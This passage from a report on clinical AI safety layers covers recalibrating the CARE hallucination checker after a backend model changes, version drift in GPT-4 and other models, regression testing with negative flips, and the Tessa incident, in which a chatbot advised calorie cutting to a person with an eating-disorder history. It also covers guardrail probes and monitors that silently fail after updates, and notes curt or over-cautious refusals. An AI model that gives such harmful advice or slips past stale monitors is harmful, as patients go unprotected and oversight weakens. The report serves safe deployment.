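The vendor calibrated on the old model and chose a threshold of 0.6. If it keeps that threshold, the new model's hallucinations go unflagged in 44 of the 200 documents, or 22%. Clinicians would see almost as many flags as before, so nothing on the screen would alert them to the problem. Recalibration raises the threshold to 0.8 and reduces the 44 documents to 28. On a 30-sentence summary, the clinician would then have about ten flags to check, up from four.

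Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the risk can rise when the live cases differ from the calibration cases, but it is too loose to help here. For each calibration document, it adds the largest gap between any event's probability in the old population and its probability in the new one. With 200 documents, a gap of only half a percentage point adds 100 points to the 15% target. The resulting limit of 115% guarantees nothing, though the real risk may rise by far less than 100 points, or even fall.

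Even a change of settings can make recalibration necessary. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept eight small models and their tasks fixed and changed only the temperature and the quantisation after calibration. They used a related method that returns a set of possible answers, which should include the right one 90% of the time. On a hard multiple-choice test, the sets met that target when the settings matched those used in calibration. When the settings differed, the sets included the right answer 64% of the time on average and 51% in the worst case. On another of the four tests, the average stayed within a few points of the target. These sets depend on the model's own probabilities, which temperature alters directly, so a checker that reads finished text would probably be less affected.

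### What happens to an old threshold

In their summariser experiment, Bedi and colleagues repeated the labelling, scoring and calibration for each model. They did not test keeping the old threshold when a vendor changes the summariser, and they warn that the results "should not be read as plug-and-play threshold transfer".

They did test old thresholds on changes in the data, though not on a new summariser. When they calibrated the omission thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the risk stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 pairings and reached 15.5% in the other. This is mildly reassuring, but it is largely because the omission thresholds are so cautious. The hallucination threshold has less margin. After calibration on the shorter discharge records, it let hallucinations through in 17.5% of the longer ones, which offer more chances to miss one.

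The closest direct evidence comes from a different kind of safety layer. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both probe and threshold fixed when they replaced the model with an updated version. In 18 comparisons across 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell to half or less in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. CARE's judge reads only text, so its threshold may be more stable than a probe's, but nobody has shown that it is.

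In the same experiments, the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before. Good ranking doesn't show that the old threshold is still valid, though vendors often report it as evidence that a detector works. If a new model lowers every score by 0.2, the ranking is unchanged, but the old threshold lets through errors that it used to catch. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that hallucination detectors trained on one model ranked other models' errors nearly as well, but this doesn't show that the same threshold would work for those models. Some detectors can't even rank a new model's errors well without retraining. *HALT* (2026), which uses the probabilities a model gives to its own words, needs a separately trained detector for each model.

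An old threshold can also become too strict. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrated language-model judges to a 10% error target on one benchmark and then used them on others. The error rate rose as high as 20% when the judges moved from an easier benchmark to a harder one. It fell to between 3.5% and 6.7% when they moved the other way, which meant the threshold was stricter than necessary. Without labels, a vendor may not be able to tell whether a threshold has become too loose or too strict. In image segmentation, *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) found that a reused threshold exceeded its risk target in 12 of 15 combinations, and that the unlabelled outputs did not reveal the failures.

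### Results after recalibration

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five datasets: conversations between doctors and patients, hospital stays, chest X-ray reports, multi-note discharge records and biomedical research articles. They randomly split each dataset into calibration and test documents 100 times. On average, CARE flagged 8–24% of summary sentences and caught 83–95% of the hallucinated ones. A hallucination went unflagged in 5.7–12.8% of documents, within the 15% target on every dataset. CARE assumes that the calibration and test documents come from the same population. Random splitting ensures that they do, so these results show that the method works when the assumption holds, but not whether it will hold in a hospital.

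For two of the datasets, they then replaced the summariser, Llama-3.3-70B, with three newer models and recalibrated for each:

| Summariser | Visit notes with an unflagged hallucination | Sentences flagged in visit notes | Hospital-stay summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Sentences flagged in hospital-stay summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 13.7% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
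| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 37.8% | 12.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 62.0% | 12.7% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.5% | 48.3% | 11.1% | 40.9% |

Recalibration kept the risk under the target every time, and omissions stayed within their target too. This is good evidence that the procedure can be used with different backends. However, recalibration also produced roughly three to five times as many hallucination flags. With GPT-5, a clinician would have to check 62% of the sentences in a visit note, which saves little work compared with reading the whole note.

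Bedi and colleagues suggest that the newer models wrote more sentences that the judge considered only partly supported. Their figures also imply more outright hallucinations, at least as GPT-5 labelled them. With Gemini as the summariser, CARE caught 95.1% of the hallucinated sentences but still missed at least one in 13.4% of visit notes. The notes must therefore have averaged at least about 2.7 hallucinated sentences, compared with about 1.2 for Llama. Longer notes could account for some of the difference.

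Two models that perform similarly can need very different amounts of human review. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extract findings from 100 radiology reports. The two models did almost equally well. But to keep errors among the accepted findings to 10%, the conformal prediction method sent 19.6% of Llama's findings to human review and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's, because GPT-4.1's confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. At a 5% target, the method accepted no findings from either model.

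The choice of judge makes a similar difference. Bedi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital could run on its own machines, and recalibrated. On both datasets they tried, CARE then flagged every sentence of every summary. The guarantee held because no hallucination went unflagged, but the flags could not help a reader tell hallucinations from accurate sentences. A buyer who hears that a layer "controls risk at 15%" therefore also needs to know what share of sentences it flags.

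### What recalibration costs

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes recalibration on fresh data as the standard remedy after an update. *ConformalGuard* (2026) lists the steps for an updated scoring model in order: freeze it, collect new calibration cases, score them, recompute the threshold and only then deploy. For a new summariser, the vendor also has to generate new summaries and label them.

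Machine labels are cheap. Bedi and colleagues estimate that calibrating CARE on 100 documents costs $0.58 in API fees for chest X-ray reports and $113.89 for multi-note discharge records. Three quarters of the larger sum pays for judging which source sentences are important, a step that doesn't depend on which model wrote the summary. After a change of backend, a vendor could in principle reuse those judgments for the same source documents and redo only the other steps. But if the vendor has tuned the new model's prompt on those documents, the model will probably do better on them than on future patients, and the threshold will be too lenient. Calibrating on new documents avoids this problem.

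Clinicians' labels take far longer to obtain. In the study described below, clinicians took about 11 minutes to review one document. At that speed, 200 documents would take about 38 hours, and labelling every sentence is probably slower than reviewing. Even so, a few weeks of one clinician's time would fit within the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives before it retires a model, if the vendor starts promptly.

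Some recalibration needs no new labels. Shire and Kim brought their false-alarm rate back to its target by rescoring stored prompts that they already knew were harmless. This works because only harmless prompts can cause false alarms, and they remain harmless when the model changes. CARE's guarantee concerns missed hallucinations, so recalibrating it requires someone to check the new model's outputs and label the hallucinations.

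The labelling is done once for each change, while the extra flags take up clinicians' time on every document until the next change. Flags for omissions are the heavier burden. On the multi-note discharge records, CARE highlighted 66% of the source, about 236 sentences per patient, even with the original summariser.

### The clinician study

Three clinicians who co-authored *CARE* completed 75 reviews of visit notes and hospital-stay summaries, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. They marked important missing content and edited the summaries.

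Without CARE, clinicians found 50.4% of the true omissions. With it, the figure rose to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. However, the 79.0% counts every omission that CARE highlighted, whether or not the clinician responded to it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). Fewer than one in five of CARE's omission flags pointed to a true omission, although the clinicians' own marks were no more precise.

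The study found no sign that CARE improved the finished summaries. In the 70 edited summaries that GPT-5 relabelled, omissions had fallen by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. Clinicians also edited flagged hallucinations no more often than unflagged ones. The study does support the claim that flags put more omissions in front of a clinician in the same time. But it compared flags with no flags, so it can't show how clinicians would cope if a new backend tripled the number of flags.

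### What a 15% target promises

Bedi and colleagues chose 15% as a moderate example and don't recommend it for clinical use. In a hospital that discharges 100 patients a day, it would allow up to 15 summaries a day, on average, to reach a doctor with an unflagged hallucination.

The omission target limits only the share of omissions that CARE misses, so a long record with dozens of omissions can still have some that go unhighlighted. On the multi-note discharge records, CARE missed 9% of omissions on average but left at least one unhighlighted in 94% of documents. If the missed omission is that the doctors stopped a blood thinner, highlighting the others does not make up for it.

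The hallucination guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states for conformal risk control in general. A hospital calibrates only once per change and may draw an unusually easy set of documents. With 200 documents, a true hallucination rate two or three percentage points above the target would not be surprising. The omission controller's 95% confidence requirement protects against most such draws.

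Neither guarantee applies to each group of patients separately. In Shrestha and Kim's study, GPT-4.1 extracted facts from 1,000 drug labels with 97.7% accuracy overall, so a single threshold met a 5% error target without rejecting anything. But only 74% of the facts extracted from the sections on use in children were correct.

Separate thresholds for each group can correct unequal coverage if there are enough labelled cases. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a shared threshold fell short of its 90% target in 16 of 51 languages, with Khmer lowest at 84%. A threshold for each language brought all of them up to the target on average, using 75 labelled examples per language, or 3,825 in total. A hospital that wanted the same assurance for children, transplant patients and people who need an interpreter would have to label enough cases from each group again whenever the language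 model changed.

Finally, the guarantee covers only errors marked in the reference labels. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians label 46 documents independently, and CARE flagged 88% of the sentences they marked as hallucinated. But on visit notes, GPT-5 had labelled only about half of those sentences as hallucinations. The clinicians also disagreed with each other about omissions. On 15 visit notes, CARE missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is over the target.

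The note about the tennis player shows how such labels can be wrong. GPT-5 accepted a sentence about scheduling a follow-up appointment, although the printed conversation mentions no such plan. The judge scored the sentence zero and CARE flagged it. That flag looks correct, but it counts as a false alarm because GPT-5 accepted the sentence.

GPT-5 and the judge could plausibly make the same mistakes because both are OpenAI models, and labelling errors do more damage when they do. Bedi and colleagues simulated this by removing hallucination labels from sentences that the judge considered supported. After calibration on the altered labels, hallucinations went unflagged in 27% of the multi-note discharge records, nearly twice the target. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would avoid the problem, but no clinician had checked the labels for those records.

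## What has been observed when clinical models are updated

The discharge tool that became more dangerous with a better model was an invented example. Researchers have measured many real updates, but mostly by questioning language models without a safety layer. Their results show how a backend's own behaviour can change between versions, but not how many of the new errors a given checker would catch.

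### Two snapshots of GPT-4

The best-known comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same questions across eight tasks. Asked whether a number was prime, the March snapshot was right 84.0% of the time and the June snapshot 51.1%. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%.

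Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, concluded that the March and June versions of GPT-4 were both guessing whether numbers were prime, and that only the habitual guess had changed. The first version of the prime-number study tested only primes, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March model called nearly all of them prime and the June model called nearly all of them composite.

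That criticism is right about the June snapshot. In the later version of the study, which used equal numbers of primes and composites, the June snapshot called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it scored about the same as if it had always given one answer. But the March snapshot's 84% is too high for a model that always guesses "prime". The likely explanation is that the March snapshot could spot many composites divisible by 2, 3 or 5, as most random composites are, but Narayanan and Kapoor had removed those with small factors. The March snapshot also wrote out its steps when the prompt asked for them, while the June snapshot usually just gave an answer. The June snapshot may still have had the ability, but the old prompt no longer brought it out.

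Clinical testers can repeat the mistake in the first version of the study. If a vendor tests a triage tool only on patients who need an ambulance, a new model that sends everyone to hospital will score 100%.

On the licensing questions, which are more relevant to medicine, GPT-4 changed 12.2% of its answers between the snapshots, but its accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points. So between 4.2% and 8.2% of all the questions must have gone from right in March to wrong in June (negative flips), and up to 4% from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 changed 27.9% of its answers, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Some of these changes are random, since even two runs of the same GPT-3.5 snapshot disagreed on 3–7% of opinion-survey questions. Still, a model's average accuracy can stay stable while the patients it gets wrong change substantially.

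### Accuracy on medical questions

Since then, newer models have mostly done better on medical exams. A 2026 meta-analysis, *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, reports pooled accuracy on biomedical questions of 59.3% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 81.9% for GPT-4, and 90.1% for GPT-4o and o1. The pooled studies used different questions, so part of the rise could come from easier tests. But *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology* (2026) tested every model on the same 149 Japanese board-exam questions, and accuracy rose from 40.3% with GPT-3.5 to 67.8% with GPT-4 and 76.5% with GPT-5.

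One update seems to have brought only improvement. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, put 191 sample questions for the UK licensing exam to ChatGPT in June 2023 and again in December 2024, selecting "GPT-4" both times. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with multiple-choice options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. It also rose in all five areas of competence, from diagnosis to prescribing. The paper gives a p-value of 1.00 for the larger gain, which would mean no evidence of change, but this can't be right because a net gain of 26 questions out of 191 implies a p-value of about 0.01 or less. A more serious weakness is that the questions were public and ChatGPT could browse the web, so the later model may have been exposed to the answers.

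Whether a vendor can predict where a new model will be weak seems to depend on the model's developer. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (2026) reports nearly uniform gains across topics from GPT-4o to GPT-5. For Google's Gemini, however, a topic's score with the first version was almost no help in predicting its score with version 2.5.

Results on decisions about individual patients are less reassuring, though the samples are tiny. In *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with the reference decision on managing abnormal cervical tissue in 16 of 23 cases (69.57%) and GPT-5 in 15 (65.22%). GPT-5 did better on precancerous lesions but worse on the seven cancers, where it agreed in three cases (42.86%) compared with GPT-4o's five (71.43%). A difference of two patients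 is too small to show that GPT-5 is worse at cancer care, but a vendor that saw this result in its own tests should collect more cancer cases before switching.

A model's accuracy can also drift while its name stays the same. *Large language models for tympanostomy patient education* reports daily tests of three systems on questions about ear-tube surgery between August and October 2025. ChatGPT 4o's agreement with the clinical guideline fell by about 5.8 percentage points in 72 days, while the two Google systems stayed stable. This is weak evidence of a real change, because with three systems there is roughly a 7% chance that at least one would show a trend this strong by luck.

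### What "GPT-4" means in evidence reviews

Names like "GPT-4" also make studies harder to combine. In the October letter *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) criticised a meta-analysis of language models in mental health care for pooling results under that label. Studies of "GPT-4" may have used any of several snapshots, and those of "ChatGPT" may have used different models altogether. Zhang argued that the pooled estimate therefore "corresponds to no single system a clinician could deploy".

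Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), two of whom wrote the review, accept Zhang's main point in *Authors' Reply* and describe the pooled figure as an average over several closely related models. They also point out, correcting Zhang, that the review recorded model versions and test dates where the original studies gave them, and listed them in an appendix. Many differences between the studies, including prompts and patients, could explain the variation in results, and they say that nobody can tell from the pooled data how much is due to the model version.

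A hospital that reads "GPT-4 detects depression with high sensitivity" therefore can't assume that the result applies to the model its system uses. Both sides of the exchange want researchers to report the exact model version and test date, as the reporting guideline TRIPOD-LLM recommends.

### Output format

Some of the most extreme results in the 2023 study came from changes in format. Chen and colleagues asked for programming code and nothing else. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March snapshot to 10% for the June one, mainly because the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, the share was 52% for March and 70% for June. The code had improved, but the update would have broken any product that fed GPT-4's answers directly into another program.

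Chen and colleagues also asked for a yes or no in square brackets. The score for following this instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June snapshot wrote "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]". A doctor would not notice the difference, but a safety layer that searches for the exact lower-case word would stop working.

An update can also fix a format problem. When the same researchers ran GPT-4 inside a standard question-answering program, exact matches with the right answer rose from 1.2% to 37.8% after the update. In one case, the March snapshot had found the answer but gave it in a form the program couldn't read.

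These are old models, and newer ones generally follow instructions far better. Still, *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (2026) reports a similarly uneven change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Average accuracy on biomedical questions rose from 65.7% to 76.8%, but results were mixed on tasks that required a strict output format.

### Harmful advice

Exam accuracy says little about how dangerous the remaining errors are. The largest published series on this question covers Polaris, an AI agent from the company Hippocratic AI that calls patients for follow-up, education and administration but doesn't diagnose. According to *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, 6,234 US nurses and physicians took part in the testing, which covered more than 307,000 calls over four versions:

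| Version | Correct advice | Potential minor harm | Potential severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Polaris | about 80% | not given | not given |
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

The rate of correct advice rose with every version, but the severe-harm rate rose from 1.0 to 2.0 before later falling to zero. The abstract doesn't give the number of calls each version received, so it is unclear whether that rise was real. If the four versions received equal numbers of calls, 1.0 had about 46 severe cases and 2.0 about 77, a difference too large to put down to chance. If those two versions received only 10,000 calls each, the counts would be 6 and 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

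Finding no severe cases in 10,000 calls would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, or 300 in a million calls. The mix of harms changed too. If the two categories don't overlap, severe cases made up about 4% of the potentially harmful ones in version 1.0 and 43% in version 2.0. There were far fewer harmful calls in total, but a checker that mostly caught minor errors would have had much less to catch.

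The study comes from Hippocratic AI, the company that makes Polaris, which also promotes it on its website. The company used the errors it found to improve the system. That is a sensible way to build a safer product, but it means the series shows the results of updating with intensive clinical testing. It is a poor guide to what happens when a provider replaces a rented model on its own schedule.

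A smaller comparison suggests that averages can improve while the worst answers don't. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), tested 11 models on 690 difficult medical scenarios and scored each answer from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.887 with GPT-3.5 to 0.948 with GPT-4o and 0.979 with GPT-5. But the lowest score on any scenario was 0.53 for GPT-3.5, 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for GPT-5. The average for another model, CALM, fell from 0.935 in version 2 to 0.926 in version 3, and its lowest score fell from 0.19 to zero. The change in CALM's average is small enough to be due to chance, and a lowest score depends on a single answer. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, a medical AI company, and GPT-5 did the initial scoring, including for its own answers.

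### Disclaimers, refusals and escalation

Updates can also change how a model warns people and whether it tells them to get help. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou sent 500 patient questions and 1,500 medical images to models from several developers, three times each. They looked for explicit disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is an AI and can't give medical advice. The share of answers to the patient questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

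The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the comparison partly reflects differences between developers. But the rate also fell across OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5. For mammograms, it even fell between snapshots of GPT-4o, from 11.7% with the May 2024 snapshot to 1.7% with August's and zero with November's.

The study's other headline figure, a fall in the share of images given disclaimers from 19.6% to 1.05%, looks wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, and the simple average of the rates for the four 2025 models is about 10%.

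Other researchers have found much higher rates. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its responses about hip X-rays in cerebral palsy. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in all 25 text answers about back pain, but in none of the five that involved images. Disclaimer rates evidently depend heavily on the question, the interface and what researchers count. A vendor that wants a disclaimer on every answer should have its own software add it.

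Losing a disclaimer doesn't necessarily make an answer less safe. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, so a model that switched from "I am not a doctor" to "go to A&E now" would score worse on their measure while serving the patient better. Advice to seek care, usually called escalation, matters more than a disclaimer, but few studies track it from one model version to the next.

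The nearest evidence concerns refusals. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions, which a model should not answer directly, to both GPT-4 snapshots. The share that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, probably because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. The refusals also shrank from a paragraph of explanation to a one-line apology. That is a reasonable trade-off for a general chatbot, but on a mental health service a curt refusal could leave a distressed person without help, even though a test for harmful content would record an improvement.

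A change of tone can also skew the grades that people or programs give the answers. Feier and colleagues had human reviewers check a tenth of the responses and found that automated scoring gave too much credit to empathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step. A warmer new model could therefore score higher than its predecessor while sending fewer people to get help.

### The Tessa chatbot

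The best-documented public failure after an update involved a much larger change than a new snapshot. Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), and a company called Cass operated it. The version the researchers tested could give only prewritten responses. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, told NPR (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, carried by Michigan Public, 2023).

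In 2022, Cass added a generative AI question-and-answer feature as part of what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot, Tessa. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

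Rauws and NEDA agree that Cass made the change but disagree about whether NEDA knew. Rauws says it was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says Cass never told the charity, which would not have approved. According to Futurism, she also told the Wall Street Journal that Cass had not consulted NEDA. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed the feature and nobody pointed it out. Tessa's creator also seems not to have known. Four days before the shutdown, Fortune (2023) was still reporting the creator's description of a chatbot with a limited number of programmed responses.

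An earlier warning came in October 2022, when NEDA passed on a complaint that Tessa was urging people to choose "healthy" snacks. Rauws says the text was prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says that NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means.

The Tessa case shows that a product can keep its name and its reputation for safety after the vendor replaces the part that researchers tested. Researchers had tested a version that could not invent answers, but the chatbot NEDA was promoting and running could. The case doesn't show how often Tessa gave harmful advice or whether any patient came to harm.

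### How much depends on the model

A hospital might hope that the rest of the configuration matters more than the model. The main evidence for this comes from Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. Their framework, SaFE-Scale, tests 34 models from seven families on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered every question under six conditions:

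- with no extra information
- with a clinician's note supporting the right answer
- with the same note plus one distracting sentence
- with reference material from a single search
- with a report from a multi-step search
- with as much retrieved text as the model could take

A radiologist had labelled in advance which wrong answers could seriously harm a patient.

The deployment condition accounted for 45% of the variation in these high-risk errors, and the model family for 8%. For errors that were also confident, the figures were 38% and 17%. With the clinician's note, high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6% on average, and models within a family became much more alike. Better evidence could therefore make a later change of model less risky, as well as making the current model safer.

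Changing the model may still matter. Two of the conditions used notes that clinicians wrote knowing the right answers, which no retrieval system can do. Across the other four, more realistic conditions, average high-risk error ranged only from 9.6% to 12.0%. Most updates also replace a model with another from the same family, so comparing families is the wrong test for them. When models had no extra information, the typical spread within a family was 3.8 percentage points, more than the 2.4-point range across the four realistic conditions. Some of that spread comes from comparing very small models with very large ones, so an ordinary upgrade may change less.

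The effect of a configuration change also depended on the model. When Wind and colleagues added the multi-step search, average accuracy rose, but confident and dangerous errors became less common in 14 models and more common in 18. A vendor that showed this search to be safe with one model could easily find it unsafe with the next. The absolute rates are uncertain, because a second radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. Wind and colleagues advise against recording any model upgrade as a safety improvement until someone has repeated the measurements on the site's own cases.

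## Testing a new model before the switch

Repeating the measurements on a site's own cases means running the old and new versions side by side while both are still available. The work has six steps:

1. Freeze both configurations.
2. Assemble a *regression suite*, a fixed set of test cases for finding what got worse.
3. Write down the limits that the new version must meet.
4. Run both versions on the same cases, several times each.
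5. Have clinicians review every dangerous output that the old version did not produce.
6. Accept the new version, adjust it and test again, or reject it.

The vendor can do most of this testing once for all its customers, but a hospital with unusual patients will need to add its own test cases.

### Freezing both versions

Testers need a complete record of each configuration. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) describes such a record for TrialGPT 2.0, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. Before testing on past cases, the developers fixed the code, prompts, language model, decoding settings, retrieval settings, list of trials and matching rules. In a live evaluation they couldn't freeze the list of trials, which changed every week, so they used the current list for each patient and recorded the rest of the configuration. They advise treating any substantive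 change to the model, prompts, retrieval, trial list or matching rules as a new version that needs local revalidation.

The discharge tool's vendor should finish rewording the prompt for the new model before freezing anything. If the vendor keeps adjusting the prompt during the test, no single version will have been run on all the cases.

### Choosing the cases

Most of the discharge tool's test suite should be ordinary discharges, chosen at random from recent patients, to show how the tool will perform in routine use. A random sample will contain few of the most dangerous situations, so clinicians have to add them deliberately, for example a patient who takes methotrexate once a week and could die from taking it daily. They should also add past incidents and near misses, and enough children, transplant patients and people who need an interpreter to test each group separately. Testers should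 report results for the random and deliberately chosen cases separately, since the failure rate on the chosen cases is a poor estimate of the rate in routine use.

A new model can fail without making a factual error, so the test suite needs reasonable requests that an overcautious model might refuse. It should also check that the software can still extract every dose from a draft and that the drug-database search ran.

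In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) sorts the risks into six categories, each with its own tests: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, breaches of privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. For privacy, testers plant invented names and record numbers in the documents and try to make the system reveal them. For bias, they change only a patient's age, gender or ethnicity and compare the answers. For misuse, they look for prompts that break the system's rules and add the successful ones to the test suite. A compact selection of these tests becomes the frozen regression suite, which runs whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or a large part of the documents changes.

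Zhou would test more after larger changes, running the full test suite for a new model supplier but only part of it for a minor rewording of the prompt. This saves time, though a small rewording can sometimes change a model's answers a lot. The framework draws on experience with an assistant in a clinical research platform, where examples of failure include weaker refusals after a model change. Zhou has not tested whether the framework reduces failures, and the framework sets no thresholds. It works best as a checklist for finding gaps in a test suite.

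### Four combinations of model and layer

Running the old and new models with the safety layer on and off gives four results. In the earlier invented example, the discharge tool would produce these numbers of dangerous errors per 1,000 drafts:

| | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 12 |
| New model | 30 | 17 |

Patients would use the new model with the layer on, as they do the old one, so the decision depends mainly on how many errors get past the layer, which was 12 with the old model and 17 with the new one. The model itself improved, making 30 errors with the layer off compared with the old model's 50, but the layer caught only 13 of those 30, after catching 38 of the old model's 50. The vendor should therefore work on the layer first, perhaps by adding a check for omissions.

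A vendor that tested only with the layer off would report a 40% improvement. If it tested only with the layer on, it would see the tool get worse but wouldn't know why. The new model could instead make 80 errors with the layer off and 10 with it on. The tool would then be slightly safer than today's, but a fault in the layer would do much more damage.

If the safety layer is a checker, testers can grade the same draft before and after the check, without separate runs. A steering module changes what the model writes, so testers need separate runs with and without the module, which will show whether it still helps a stronger model. UpDoc's insulin app can't sensibly be tested with its safety layer off, because the language model would then be choosing insulin doses. Its testers could instead check how accurately the model records what patients say and repeats the instructions. For every design,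 testers should also count false alarms and the good outputs that the layer blocks.

### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version gets 920 of 1,000 cases right and the new version 940:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 890 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 30 |

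The net improvement of 20 cases is 50 gains minus 30 negative flips. The negative flip rate is 30 out of the 920 cases that the old version got right, or 3.3%. Dividing by all 1,000 cases would give 3.0%, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

McNemar's test shows whether the net improvement could easily be due to chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt it to language models. It uses only the 80 cases where one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions were equally good, these cases would split about evenly between gains and flips. The test measures how far they are from an even split:

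**(gains − flips)² / (gains + flips) = (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0**

Two equally good versions would produce a value of 5.0 or more about 2.5% of the time, so the improvement is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the results case by case makes the test more sensitive. If testers treated the two totals as coming from different patients, that probability would be about 8%, and they might conclude that nothing had changed.

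A statistically significant improvement isn't enough to decide whether to switch, because McNemar's test counts every gain and flip equally, regardless of clinical importance. The 50 gains might be follow-up appointments that the old version omitted, while the 30 flips might include six wrong doses of a blood thinner. The flips may also be especially likely to reach patients, because doctors have learned to trust the tool on cases it used to get right.

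Real updates can produce many flips even when the new model is clearly better. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates within model families, such as Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3, and the larger jump from Llama 2 to 3. Their six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. From Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test rose by 14.2 percentage points, yet the new model got wrong 24.7% of the questions that the old one had got right. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so some of the old model's correct answers were probably lucky guesses. On school-level maths problems, the flip rate ranged from 2.6% to 23.6% across the five updates.

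A test suite needs cases that the old model handled with ease as well as ones it found hard, because flips can occur on both. Sheng and Lu found that most flips on multiple-choice questions were on those the old model had been unsure about. The link between uncertainty and flips was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming.

The flip rate also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements. Losses were much higher with another prompt in nearly every model family. Returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements, so reverting can cause more flips than the upgrade did.

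### Setting the limits first

Testers have to set the limits before they see any results. Otherwise, someone who wants the new model can argue afterwards that 50 improvements justify six wrong doses.

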